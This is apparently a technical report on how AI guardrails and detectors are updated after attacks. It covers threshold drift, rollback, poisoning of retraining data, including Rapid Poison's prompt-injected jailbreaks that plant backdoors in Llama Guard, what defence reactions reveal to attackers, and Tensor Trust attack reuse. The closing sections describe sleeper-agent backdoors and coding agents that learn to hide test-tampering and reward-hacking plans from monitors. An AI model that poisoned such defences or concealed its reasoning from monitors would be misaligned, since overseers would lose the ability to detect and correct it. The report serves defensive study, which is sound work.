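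Shire and Kim found this pattern in real models. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models, keeping the classifier and its threshold fixed. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests and in two of the other nine. In another test, it fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The two sets of tests differed in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts, so they don't show which updates are riskiest.

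Safety training may disrupt a guardrail more than general training does. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model for 25 steps on safety data, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer reached 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general training. Each result comes from a single training run. If the effect is common, an operator who retrains the main model to resist attacks could disrupt the guardrail that protects it.

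The operator can check for the problem without new labels by running stored benign prompts through the updated model. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores and compared this check with three others. They counted the rate as damaged if it had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
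|---|---|---|
| Look for a large fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate the false positive rate from the scores' mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count the stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Estimating the rate is thus no better than counting. If the rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold using the same stored prompts. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. It doesn't necessarily restore detection, which in one test was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The stored prompts also have to be secure, because an attacker who replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful ones could raise the threshold above almost every score.

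Benign prompts alone can't reveal every loss of detection. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the model update and weakened detection of one category of harm. In three of five runs, neither the AUROC check nor the estimated rate raised an alarm. A secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the loss, but Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results and did not test it against an attacker who expected it. Their models were also fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Still, measuring both error rates after every change of model is a small burden compared with missing a fifteenfold rise in false positives.

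### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version scores live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its original system. Wrongful refusals would therefore have made up at most 0.05% of traffic, a limit that could be established without labelling any queries.

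Attackers see only the old version's decisions during shadow running, so it can't show how they will respond to the new one. To learn that, the operator has to let the new version make real decisions, and can limit the risk by starting with a small share of accounts. With a million benign requests a day, 1% of accounts would send about 10,000. If the update had raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, refusals would rise from about 10 a day to 100, and the operator would notice quickly. A rise to 0.15% would add only about 5 a day, which could easily be chance. Shadow running is better at finding small changes because both versions score the same requests.

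The operator should decide before release which results will trigger a rollback to the old version. Because a threshold may suit only one version of the main model, the operator has to restore the model, guardrail and threshold that worked together. Rolling back also reopens the weakness that the update fixed, so any temporary rule against the attack should stay in place.

### Measuring whether the loop helps

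One useful measure is the time from the first attack, even if the operator discovered it weeks later, to the point when the fix protects users. Choosing an earlier end point can make the response look much faster. *Aftershock* (2026) found that Android security fixes took a median of 21.5 days to get from the Linux kernel into Android's monthly kernel versions, but 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, although the Pixel figure comes from only eight cases. A median doesn't show how long the slowest fixes took, so *Aftershock* also reports that 39.3% of fixes were still missing from the monthly versions after 30 days and 8.5% after 90.

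Another measure is the attacker's average effort per success, which has to include the work of attackers who fail. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on Cunningham and colleagues' final system and found one serious vulnerability, but the successful attack took only 30 hours to find. An operator who reports only the average may underestimate what a skilled or lucky attacker can do.

The operator should also count repeat breaches, which are successful attacks from a family that an earlier update should have stopped. If 12 of this quarter's 40 breaches are repeats, either the earlier updates covered too few variants or later updates undid them. The other 28 involve new methods, so the operator should search more widely for attacks.

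The number of detected attacks is easy to collect but can be misleading, because it depends on both how many attacks there are and what share the operator detects. If an operator detected 900 attacks in January and 450 in June, there may have been fewer attacks in June, or the operator may have detected a smaller share of them.

| Month | Attacks | Share detected | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
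| January | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| June, if half the attackers gave up | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 |
| June, if attackers got better at evasion | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 550 |

The operator's log shows 450 detected attacks in June under either explanation. To tell the two apart, the operator has to estimate how many attacks were missed by having people review a random sample of allowed traffic. The operator can also send known attacks through the live system to see how many it catches, but that won't reveal a fall in detection caused by methods the operator doesn't know about.

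## How attackers can poison the training signal

When an operator retrains a defence on probes, attackers supply part of the training data. Attackers who know this can choose inputs to influence the next version, even if the current version blocks those inputs.

Attackers may want the next version of a defence to allow attacks that the current one blocks, or they may want it to block honest users. A company might want a spam filter to hide its rival's emails, and a spammer gains if a filter blocks so much ordinary mail that people switch it off. If a filter produces too many false positives, its operator may also loosen the blocking threshold, which lets more attacks through.

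Self-labelling makes poisoning easier, but accurate labels don't prevent it. Some of the most effective poisoning attacks use real spam or jailbreaks that work.

### How far an attacker can move an average

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how much influence an attacker gains by supplying part of a detector's data. Their detector keeps a running average of the inputs it has accepted and accepts any new input within a distance *r* of that average. Each accepted input moves the average 1/*n* of the way towards itself, where *n* is a fixed number such as 1,000.

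Suppose attackers supply a share *ν* of the accepted inputs. They do best by placing each one at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they eventually want to get through. Each of these inputs moves the average outwards by *r*/*n*. Benign inputs remain centred on the original average, so once the average has moved a distance *d*, a typical benign input pulls it back by *d*/*n*. The average settles where the two effects balance:

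*νr* = (1 − *ν*)*d*, so *d* = *νr*/(1 − *ν*)

The table shows the expected displacement for *n* = 1,000.

| Attackers' share of accepted inputs | After 1,000 accepted inputs | Where the average settles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03*r* | 0.05*r* |
| 20% | 0.14*r* | 0.25*r* |
| 50% | 0.39*r* | *r* |

The detector blocks an attack that lies 1.2*r* from the original average. Attackers with a 20% share can eventually bring the average to within 0.95*r* of the attack, and the detector then accepts it. With a 5% share, they can never bring the average closer than about 1.15*r*.

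The formula assumes that the detector accepts every benign input, no matter how far the average has moved. In reality, it would start to reject benign inputs on the far side. Fewer inputs would then pull the average back, so it would move further. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector whose operator stops updating it, and restores a safe version, when the false positive rate exceeds a limit *α*. The expected displacement then stays below:

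*r*(*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

With *ν* = 20% and *α* = 0.5%, this is 0.256*r*, barely more than before.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data, depending on the attack. When they simulated the attack that needed 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the data and succeeded with 16%.

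*ν* is the attacker's share of the training data, and a guardrail's operator may train on only a tiny part of the traffic. An attacker may therefore reach a 15% share without the expense of supplying 15% of a busy website's traffic. If the operator trains on 100 confirmed probes a week, an attacker who sent 20 of them has a 20% share. A guardrail is far more complicated than a running average, so the formula can't predict how much damage those 20 probes would do.

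A detector that forgets old data quickly is also easier for attackers to shift. If they control all the incoming data, they can shift its average by 3*r* with 3*n* inputs. If the detector instead starts with *n* inputs and gives equal weight to everything it has ever accepted, the same shift takes at least 19*n*. But it also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

### Early attacks on spam filters and network monitors

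In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to make SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, block legitimate mail. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on incoming mail and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. Each of these messages contained tens of thousands of common words. SpamBayes scores a word by how often it appears in spam compared with legitimate mail, so training on the messages raised the spam scores of all those words.

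Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones. Before smoothing, its spam score is 1/21, or about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 10 spam and 100 legitimate messages, would rise from 0.09 to 0.52.

In the experiment, attack messages made up only 1% of about 10,000 training messages, but the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages would have been easy to notice, however, because when they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together.

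A second attack was less conspicuous because it targeted one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 spam messages containing words that the email was likely to include. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 emails tested.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tried to make a detector miss attacks instead. The detector looks for unusual surges in network traffic, such as those caused by someone flooding a website to take it offline. It uses the previous week's data to learn how traffic normally varies, so an attacker can add erratic junk traffic one week to make a flood look normal the next.

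Using data from Abilene, a research network, Rubinstein and colleagues found that adding 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the false negative rate from 4% to 24%. A slower attack, increasing traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, gave the attacker a 50% chance of avoiding detection. The detector learned to treat each week's poisoned traffic as normal, as in the slow attacks on Khilar's query monitors.

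### Attacks on guardrails and language models

Rapid response gives attackers an unusual opportunity because it uses a language model to generate many training examples from each observed jailbreak. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who can submit only working jailbreaks and cannot change benign examples or labels. The attacker adds a prompt injection to each jailbreak, aimed at the model that generates the training examples. If the injection works, the model writes harmless requests chosen by the attacker, and the operator trains the defence to treat them as jailbreaks.

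Huang and colleagues trained Llama Guard 4 on about 3,000 ordinary requests and 3,000 jailbreaks generated from 900 originals. Poisoning 18 of the originals poisoned up to 1% of the training set.

The resulting guardrails mainly blocked the kinds of harmless requests that the attacker had targeted. One blocked every multiple-choice question in the test, and another blocked 98% of questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects, the average false positive rate was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% on other subjects. A guardrail poisoned against the name "ChatGPT" blocked at least 95% of requests that mentioned it, but no more than 19% of those that mentioned Claude. An attacker could use such poisoning to make a service useless for one profession, or to stop it from discussing a competitor.

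Other poisoned guardrails had a backdoor, which means that a hidden cue made them behave differently. When Huang and colleagues added a certain harmless phrase to plainly harmful requests, the guardrail allowed 96% of them. It allowed 98% with a related phrase that had never appeared in its training data. In another experiment, the guardrail allowed 87% of harmful requests that included a passage about Harry Potter characters as the cue, compared with 6% after clean training. It also allowed 55% of jailbreaks that combined the cue with a strategy it had just been trained to block.

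Each original jailbreak produced only about three training examples in these tests. Peng and colleagues tried 1,000 times to produce variants for each strategy, in some cases starting from a single example, so one poisoned jailbreak could have much more influence in their design.

Adding clean data may not prevent poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning showed the same pattern. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, by contrast, the damage depends on the attacker's share of the data. Keeping poisoned examples below a fixed percentage may therefore limit gradual drift but not prevent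 a backdoor.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that poisons a main model's safety training so that the model refuses certain topics or groups of users but otherwise works normally. Attackers can also cause false refusals without poisoning, by exploiting mistakes that a guardrail already makes. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a separate way to disrupt a service.

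The evidence on update loops comes from experiments and simulations. The early studies used stored email and recorded network traffic. Huang and colleagues say that Anthropic uses rapid response in some of its safeguards, but they attacked guardrails they had trained themselves and don't identify any poisoned loop in deployment. A real attacker would have to get enough jailbreaks into the training set without knowing how the operator selects them. But an operator might not notice or disclose a backdoor, so the absence of a public case would be weak evidence that deployed loops are safe.

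### What the defences cost

The operator can limit how much any one source contributes to an update. In the example of 100 probes a week, a limit of two per account would force an attacker who wants a 20% share to use ten accounts instead of one. The limit should also cover the variants generated from each probe, or a single account could still fill much of the training set. This defence is weak where accounts are free, and it discards probes from the most persistent attackers, who may be the ones worth learning from.

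Provenance records show where each training example came from, including the account, the date, the original probe and the person who approved it. If a probe turns out to be poisoned, the operator can use these records to find and remove every variant of it, though they don't prevent poisoning. The operator should then retrain from a version of the model that predates the poison. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites research in which backdoors survived later safety training, including adversarial training. Keeping these records means storing information about users for longer, which may conflict with promises to delete it.

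Another defence is to discard examples that make the model worse on a trusted test set. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each suspect message and compared their mistakes on 50 other messages. Adding an attack message full of common words made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4 extra mistakes. A simple cut-off therefore caught all the attack messages without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested.

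This check failed against the attack that targeted one future email, because nothing in the test set resembled that email. It would also be slow for a large guardrail. Sangfor's takes about six hours to train, so testing 30 examples one at a time would take 180 hours. Testing them in groups would be faster but could hide the effect of a single bad example.

A random sample of benign traffic can also miss poisoning that affects only a rare subject. Suppose one request in 10,000 mentions a certain company, and a poisoned update blocks nearly all of them. A random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 74% chance of containing none. But if the operator runs the new version in shadow on a million requests, it will block almost 100 that mention the company. Someone who reads the new refusals grouped by subject should notice the pattern. The shadow run still won't reveal a backdoor, because ordinary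 traffic is unlikely to contain the cue.

Robust statistics reduce the influence of extreme values. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and adding a value of 30 raises it to 7.5, but the median rises only from 3 to 3.5. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, used this idea to build a network monitor that poisoning hardly affected and that performed about as well as the original on clean data. This approach may be less suitable for a guardrail, because its operator wants it to learn from unusual inputs. A method that ignores outliers could ignore the first examples of a new attack.

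For rapid response, the operator can check each jailbreak for prompt injections before generating variants. When Huang and colleagues had a language model do this, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. At that miss rate, an attacker who needed 18 poisoned jailbreaks to get through would have to submit about 175. Removing the injection while keeping the jailbreak worked poorly. Among the poisoned jailbreaks the check caught, removal left nothing in 35% of cases and left parts of the injection in 56%.

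Huang and colleagues had more success with a different generator, Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. It ignored the hidden instructions, and the false positive rate on law questions fell from 98% to zero. They warn that their injections were fixed templates and that an attacker who adapted them might succeed. They also expect a specialised paraphrasing model to resist injection better than a leading general model but to write less useful variants. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence against poisoned training data, but an operator who rewrites data with a language model must also protect that model from injections.

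Human approval helps only if reviewers read the generated examples as well as the original jailbreak. A poisoned jailbreak is still a real jailbreak, so a reviewer who checks only that the original is harmful will approve it. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 60 of the 3,000 examples labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless requests. A reviewer who read 150 of the 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmless request. At half a minute per example, this would take 75 minutes.

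A single harmless example wouldn't prove an attack, since generators also produce faulty variants by accident. Several that share a subject, format or company name would be more suspicious. The usual check that each variant still asks for something harmful would remove many of these examples, whether planted or accidental.

### Fast updates and careful vetting

Most of these checks take time, and attackers can keep using a working jailbreak until the operator releases an update. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data until the operator can estimate the false positive rate reliably, for example for 24 hours. In the earlier example of an attacker who obtains 20 harmful answers an hour, a 24-hour delay would increase the total from 440 to 920, while reading 150 generated examples would add only about 25. A short delay also does little against poisoning that builds up over weeks, which the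 operator is more likely to notice by comparing each version with a much older one.

Huang and colleagues argue that rapid response cannot adapt quickly, perform well on ordinary requests and resist poisoning all at once. Their experiments show a conflict between these goals but don't prove that it is unavoidable. Replacing the generator stopped one of their attacks without adding a delay, although they didn't test the replacement against attackers who knew about it.

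Operators can also avoid part of the conflict by separating the emergency response from the permanent update. A temporary rule can hold off the attack while the operator vets the training data. Attackers can try to manipulate rules too, for example by putting a common phrase in every jailbreak so that the operator blocks that phrase. But a person can read a rule, test it on recent benign traffic and delete it in seconds, whereas a poisoned example's effects are spread across a model's weights. Automatic monitoring can't replace vetting the training data, because attackers may target the monitors as well. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies such attacks on the tools that warn operators when malware has changed.

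## What the defence's reactions reveal to attackers

Attackers can learn from an operator's reactions without touching the training data. A block shows an attacker that the defence catches that particular probe, and a ban shows that the operator noticed something about the account. When an update stops a working attack, everyone who was using it learns that the operator has found it. An operator could avoid revealing any of this only by never reacting, which would mean stopping no attacks.

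Operators can choose when to react, how much to reveal and how predictable to be:

| Reaction | What it prevents | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Block or ban at once | Further harm from the same attack | The attacker can tell which input caused the reaction and change it |
| Wait before reacting | Attackers linking the reaction to one input | Harm during the delay |
| React to many accounts in one batch | Attackers learning from the order of the bans | Harm from the accounts detected earliest, which stay active longest |
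| Give less detail | Attackers measuring how close they are to the boundary | Honest users don't know what to change |
| Randomise some answers | Attackers relying on a single answer | Some deliberate mistakes, in either direction |

Suppose a guardrail shows its score with each refusal. An attacker who rewords a request and sees the score fall from 0.93 to 0.88 knows that the change helped. If both attempts get the same refusal without a score, the attacker learns much less. But a nurse who asks about overdoses and gets that refusal doesn't know how to rephrase the question.

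### Four phases of an attack on Facebook

In March 2011, Facebook ran 25 billion automatic checks a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, divided each contest with an attacker into four phases:

1. Attack: the attack is running, and Facebook has not noticed it.
2. Detect: Facebook has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response, for example by training a model.
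3. Defence: the response works, and the attacker has not noticed it.
4. Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is changing the attack.

The attack does its harm during Attack and Detect, so Facebook tried to shorten those phases and lengthen Defence and Mutate.

To lengthen the Mutate phase, in which attackers adapt to a defence, Stein and colleagues chose signals that are hard for an attacker to change. Early phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts. When Facebook filtered the wording, they added punctuation and images. Facebook then began using other signals, including the senders' network addresses, so the phishers had to send their messages through networks of hijacked computers. A slightly less predictive signal may therefore be the better choice if it is harder for attackers to change.

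To lengthen the Defence phase, Facebook hid its response from attackers. Suspected phishers could still see their own messages, but the intended victims could not, which stopped the harm immediately without alerting the phishers. A phisher with a second account could presumably check whether the messages arrived, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did with a test mailbox, so hiding the response mainly gains time. The operator of a guardrail can hide its response less easily, because users can see whether the language model has answered their question.

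Stein and colleagues also preferred a fast, rough response to a slower, better one. In their example, a 2% false positive rate on an attack that affects 1,000 users is better than a 1% rate a day later, when the attack affects 100,000. Phishing spreads quickly on a social network because each stolen account gives the attacker access to its owner's friends.

### Delayed bans in online games

Riot Games, which makes the online game League of Legends, deliberately delays some bans. Its anti-cheat team said in */dev* (2018) that it often stayed silent to hide how it detected cheating. The Riot developer mirageofpenguins gave a fuller explanation in */dev* before the release of Vanguard, the game's current anti-cheat system. Openly blocking a cheat on the player's computer can show the cheat's developer how Riot detected it. In such cases, Vanguard records the cheat and Riot acts later, so that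 the ban seems arbitrary. Riot had also hidden traps in the game, but each worked only once because cheaters examined the resulting bans and soon found the trap.

About three months after the release, mirageofpenguins reported in a second */dev* post that the average cheater was playing fewer than 10 games before being banned, down from more than 45. Most of the remaining delay was deliberate, because banning cheaters sooner would prompt cheat developers to update sooner, and Riot would then need longer to detect the new versions. Some ban waves have no tactical purpose, such as when Riot banned 35,000 cheaters in under 48 hours because its staff had just come back from a holiday.

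Cheating fell to about one ranked game in 200 after the release, but Vanguard also blocks many cheats outright and makes bans harder to escape, so the fall doesn't show that delaying bans works. Riot has published no comparison of delayed and immediate bans.

Facebook's four phases help show when a delay is worthwhile. If an attack works for *A* days in each cycle and fails for *D* days, it works for a share *A*/(*A* + *D*) of the time. Suppose Riot needs five days to detect a new cheat and bans its users at once, and the cheat's developer needs two days to replace it. The cheat works for 5 days in every 7, or 71% of the time. If Riot waits three more days before banning anyone, the cheat works for 8 days per cycle. The delay lowers the cheat's share of the time only if the developer then needs more than 3.2 days to replace it. If the replacement took eight days, the cheat would work only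 half the time.

This calculation assumes that each day of waiting does the same amount of harm. That is reasonable for Riot, because a cheater spoils one game at a time. On Facebook, a phishing attack could grow exponentially within hours, so waiting is far more harmful. A guardrail's operator can avoid part of the problem by blocking a dangerous answer at once but delaying the ban on the account.

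A delay also achieves little when accounts are cheap. Suppose a cheat has eight features, one of which Riot can detect. If bans are immediate, the developer can switch on one feature at a time until one leads to a ban. If bans come a week later, the developer can run eight accounts at once, each with a different feature, and have the answer in a week. Before Vanguard, a ready-made account cost about $1.99, so eight would have cost about $16. Vanguard makes this test more expensive because Riot can also ban the computer.

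### A defence that keeps changing

Delays slow attackers, but what attackers learn stays useful until the defence changes. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that attackers can always exploit a fixed model. They submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then resubmit that input repeatedly. If the model's error rate is *r*, the first mistake takes 1/*r* attempts on average. For an image classifier that gets 2% of pictures wrong, that is 50 attempts. An attacker with 10,000 attempts could then make it fail on the remaining 9,950. To limit failures to 5% of those 10,000 attempts, the classifier would need an error rate of about one in 10,000.

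Randomising the model's answers doesn't solve this if the probabilities stay the same. The attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time, then keep reusing it.

Goodfellow proposed models that keep changing while in use. His simplest example refuses to classify any input it has already received, so an attacker has to find a new mistake every time. The attack then succeeds on at most about 2% of attempts. He didn't intend this as a practical defence. A spam filter built this way might refuse to classify a newsletter because another recipient had already submitted it, and an attacker could get past the check by altering each copy slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance.

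Goodfellow hoped that better methods would make attackers' knowledge of a model go out of date, so that someone who knew everything about Monday's model would know less about Tuesday's. Limiting the number of queries would help by keeping attackers from finding weaknesses faster than updates remove them. He presented no experimental results and thought that changing the model would probably be necessary but not sufficient. Operators also can't change a defence freely, because its boundary has to stay close to the real division between harmful and harmless inputs.

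Riot Games' *Vanguard hits new bans per second record* reports that cheating in the shooting game VALORANT increased during a holiday period when staff could not release new detections. Players may also have had more time to cheat during the holidays, so the pause may not explain the whole increase.

### Yesterday's attack on today's detector

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested whether ordinary retraining makes an attacker's knowledge go out of date. They trained three detectors to separate malicious network traffic from benign traffic, and retrained them daily on a random sample of all the data so far. None of the retraining data contained adversarial examples. The attacker had full access to the first day's detectors and used them to compute perturbations. The table shows the detectors'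 accuracy under a PGD attack.

| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear classifier | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Retraining weakened the old attacks but didn't always stop them. The standard network caught all the malicious traffic when there was no attack, 50% under the same-day attack, 90% a day later and 86% the day after that. By Goodfellow's reasoning, an attacker could try stored attacks until one worked and then keep using it. If one in ten still worked, finding one would take about ten attempts.

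The experiment covered three days of one data set, and the attacker never updated the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy also changed the numbers the detectors receive, whereas a real attacker has to change the network traffic itself and keep it working. They expect retraining to have little effect on attackers who make random changes without studying the detector.

Attacks that work on one version of a defence often work on others because successive versions have so much in common. The attacks that beat the final version of Ziegler and colleagues' story filter worked nearly as well on earlier versions. Replay may add to this problem by making each new version more like the one before.

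### What an update gives away

Attackers can find out what the operator fixed by comparing two versions of a defence. If they can download both versions, they can run the same inputs through each. If the defence runs only on the operator's servers, they can save its outputs and send the same inputs again after an update.

Suppose the old version of the defence allowed 400 of an attacker's 1,000 stored requests, and the new version blocks 12 of those 400. If all 12 use the same disguise, the attacker knows which technique the operator has found, and that the other 388 requests still get through. The attacker can also use any requests that the old version blocked but the new one allows. Ghiani and colleagues found similar regressions, called negative flips, in malware detectors.

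Comparing the old and new versions of a defence also helps people who don't yet have a working attack. If they run a large, unsorted collection of prompts through both, the prompts that only the new version blocks are probably harmful requests that the old version wrongly allowed. Those requests will still work on any system that still runs the old version. An operator can make the comparison harder to interpret by releasing several fixes together, but this delays the fixes that are ready first.

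### Attack records from Tensor Trust

People who defend against attacks can become attackers. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies this in Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model. Other players try to make the model reply "access granted", and take part of the balance if they succeed. Players can read the full text of each attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the outcome.

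The study used 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, including 415,644 on other players. For each attack that a player received for the first time, Chen and colleagues selected up to five others for comparison. These had circulated in the previous 24 hours among players with similar balances and the same language model, but had never reached that player. The table shows how often players used each kind of attack against someone else within a week.

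| Attack | Share reused |
|---|---|
| Broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Failed, but revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Near miss | 1.0% |
| Failed | 0.72% |
| Matched attack that never reached the player | 0.03% |

Players were 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had beaten them than a matched one, depending on the statistical adjustments. In a near miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but then continued, so the game counted it as a failure. Most of these replies looked like successes to a person who didn't know the outcome, but players rarely copied the attacks that produced them. They seem to have relied on whether an attack had worked under the rules. An operator who hides that outcome, as Facebook did with its phishers, may therefore withhold the part of the record most useful to attackers.

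Reading attacks rarely turned peaceful players into attackers. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 percentage points. Texts that attackers had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the study, but 23.2% of the successful ones.

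The same records also helped players repair their defences. Owners returned within a week after 27% of breaches. They changed their defence in 78% of those cases, and in 45% they used the attack, or a close variant, against someone else. After a change, attacks from the same family (texts with very similar wording) became 24.5 percentage points less successful against that player, relative to other defenders (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2). This estimate is based on 203 breaches in which attacks from the family were used against both that player and others, before and after the change.

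Many of the repairs were incomplete. The exact text that had caused a breach worked 86% of the time before the change and 36% afterwards, though the two figures come from partly different breaches. The relative fall was 47.4 points for the exact text, but only 16.5 points under the loosest definition of a family. Players may have fixed particular wordings more often than the technique behind them.

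Tensor Trust differs from real systems in ways that probably increase reuse. Its rules rewarded attacks, its players had chosen to play an attacking game, and the same people attacked and defended. Most customers of a bank or chatbot have little reason to attack it. The language models used in the game also date from 2023. Chen and colleagues did not assign attacks or repairs at random, so other differences between players could explain part of the results. The game is better evidence about places where attackers and defenders read the same records, such as public incident databases and forums for security testers.

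### What to tell users, other operators and the public

Users need enough information to correct a mistake. A guardrail's operator can name the broad policy behind a refusal and offer an appeal without showing the score or the phrase that raised it. Riot lets banned players request a review but keeps its detection methods secret.

Customers who run their own applications need to know more when someone attacks them. Chen and colleagues suggest describing the technique and the instruction it defeated, and withholding the full text at least until the customer has changed the defence. A tool could also let customers test their new defence against the attack without copying the attack. Meanwhile, the operator could watch for recently successful attacks from very active accounts. Nobody has tested these proposals in a controlled study. A description might still teach the technique, and customers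 without the full text might take longer to repair their defences.

Other operators have the strongest case for receiving complete attacks, because one operator's repair doesn't protect the others. They also need examples to generate variants for training. Riot shares the cheats it finds with Tencent, which runs a separate anti-cheat system for Riot's games in China, but mirageofpenguins says that Riot shares neither Vanguard's code nor its data. An operator who receives a shared attack should still check it for the kind of hidden instructions that Huang and colleagues used for poisoning.

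The public can judge a defence from its error rates and response times without seeing working attacks. mirageofpenguins published such figures, including a false positive rate below one in 10,000 bans. But that figure counts only bans that Riot reversed, and outsiders can't check how many wrongly banned players failed to get a reversal. Secrecy can also hide a weak defence, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to them. An operator can keep the details from the public but still give them to independent testers, through a bounty programme or under a confidentiality agreement, and publish their findings after the fix has reached users.

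## When training on detections teaches concealment

A spammer decides how to adapt after an operator blocks them, but when the unwanted behaviour comes from the operator's own language model, the model adapts through the operator's training.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes cheats by altering the tests its program has to pass. The operator runs a detector on the agent's work and penalises every cheat it catches. Training makes the penalised behaviour rarer, but the agent may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat only in ways the detector misses. In both cases the agent earns the same reward and the detector flags nothing.

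If 1,000 attempts include 600 honest solutions, 300 cheats that the detector catches and 100 that it misses, 700 earn a reward, and one in seven of those is a cheat. Training strengthens the missed cheats along with the honest solutions. If cheating is easier than solving the problem, the missed cheats can become more common with each round, even if the agent has no intention of hiding them.

### Sleeper agents

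In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in the input, and then to do something harmful. These were backdoors, like those in the poisoned guardrails. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their cues more precisely. These models then looked safe in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

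Suppose a model misbehaves in response to one exact phrase and also to 99 similar ones. Testers who don't know the exact phrase will probably find some of the similar ones first. The operator trains the model to behave well on those, and it learns to behave well on the rest of the 99 too. In a test with phrases drawn at random from the hundred, the model would then misbehave 99% less often, but anyone who knew the exact phrase could still use it.

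The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so their result shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that ordinary training would create one. This limitation matters less for poisoning, since an attacker would also plant the behaviour on purpose. For misbehaviour that nobody planted, the better evidence comes from experiments on reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking often appears in reinforcement learning without anyone teaching it.

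### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The chain of thought may show that a model is about to cheat, which makes it useful to a monitor.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a monitor's findings affect the reward. According to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), the monitor read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and the training penalised reasoning that contained a plan to reward hack. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, a result known as "obfuscated reward hacking". A model can avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its reasoning, which may be a much smaller change than giving up the plan. Baker and colleagues used correct labels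 only for evaluation, so nothing in the training signal could correct the monitor's mistakes.

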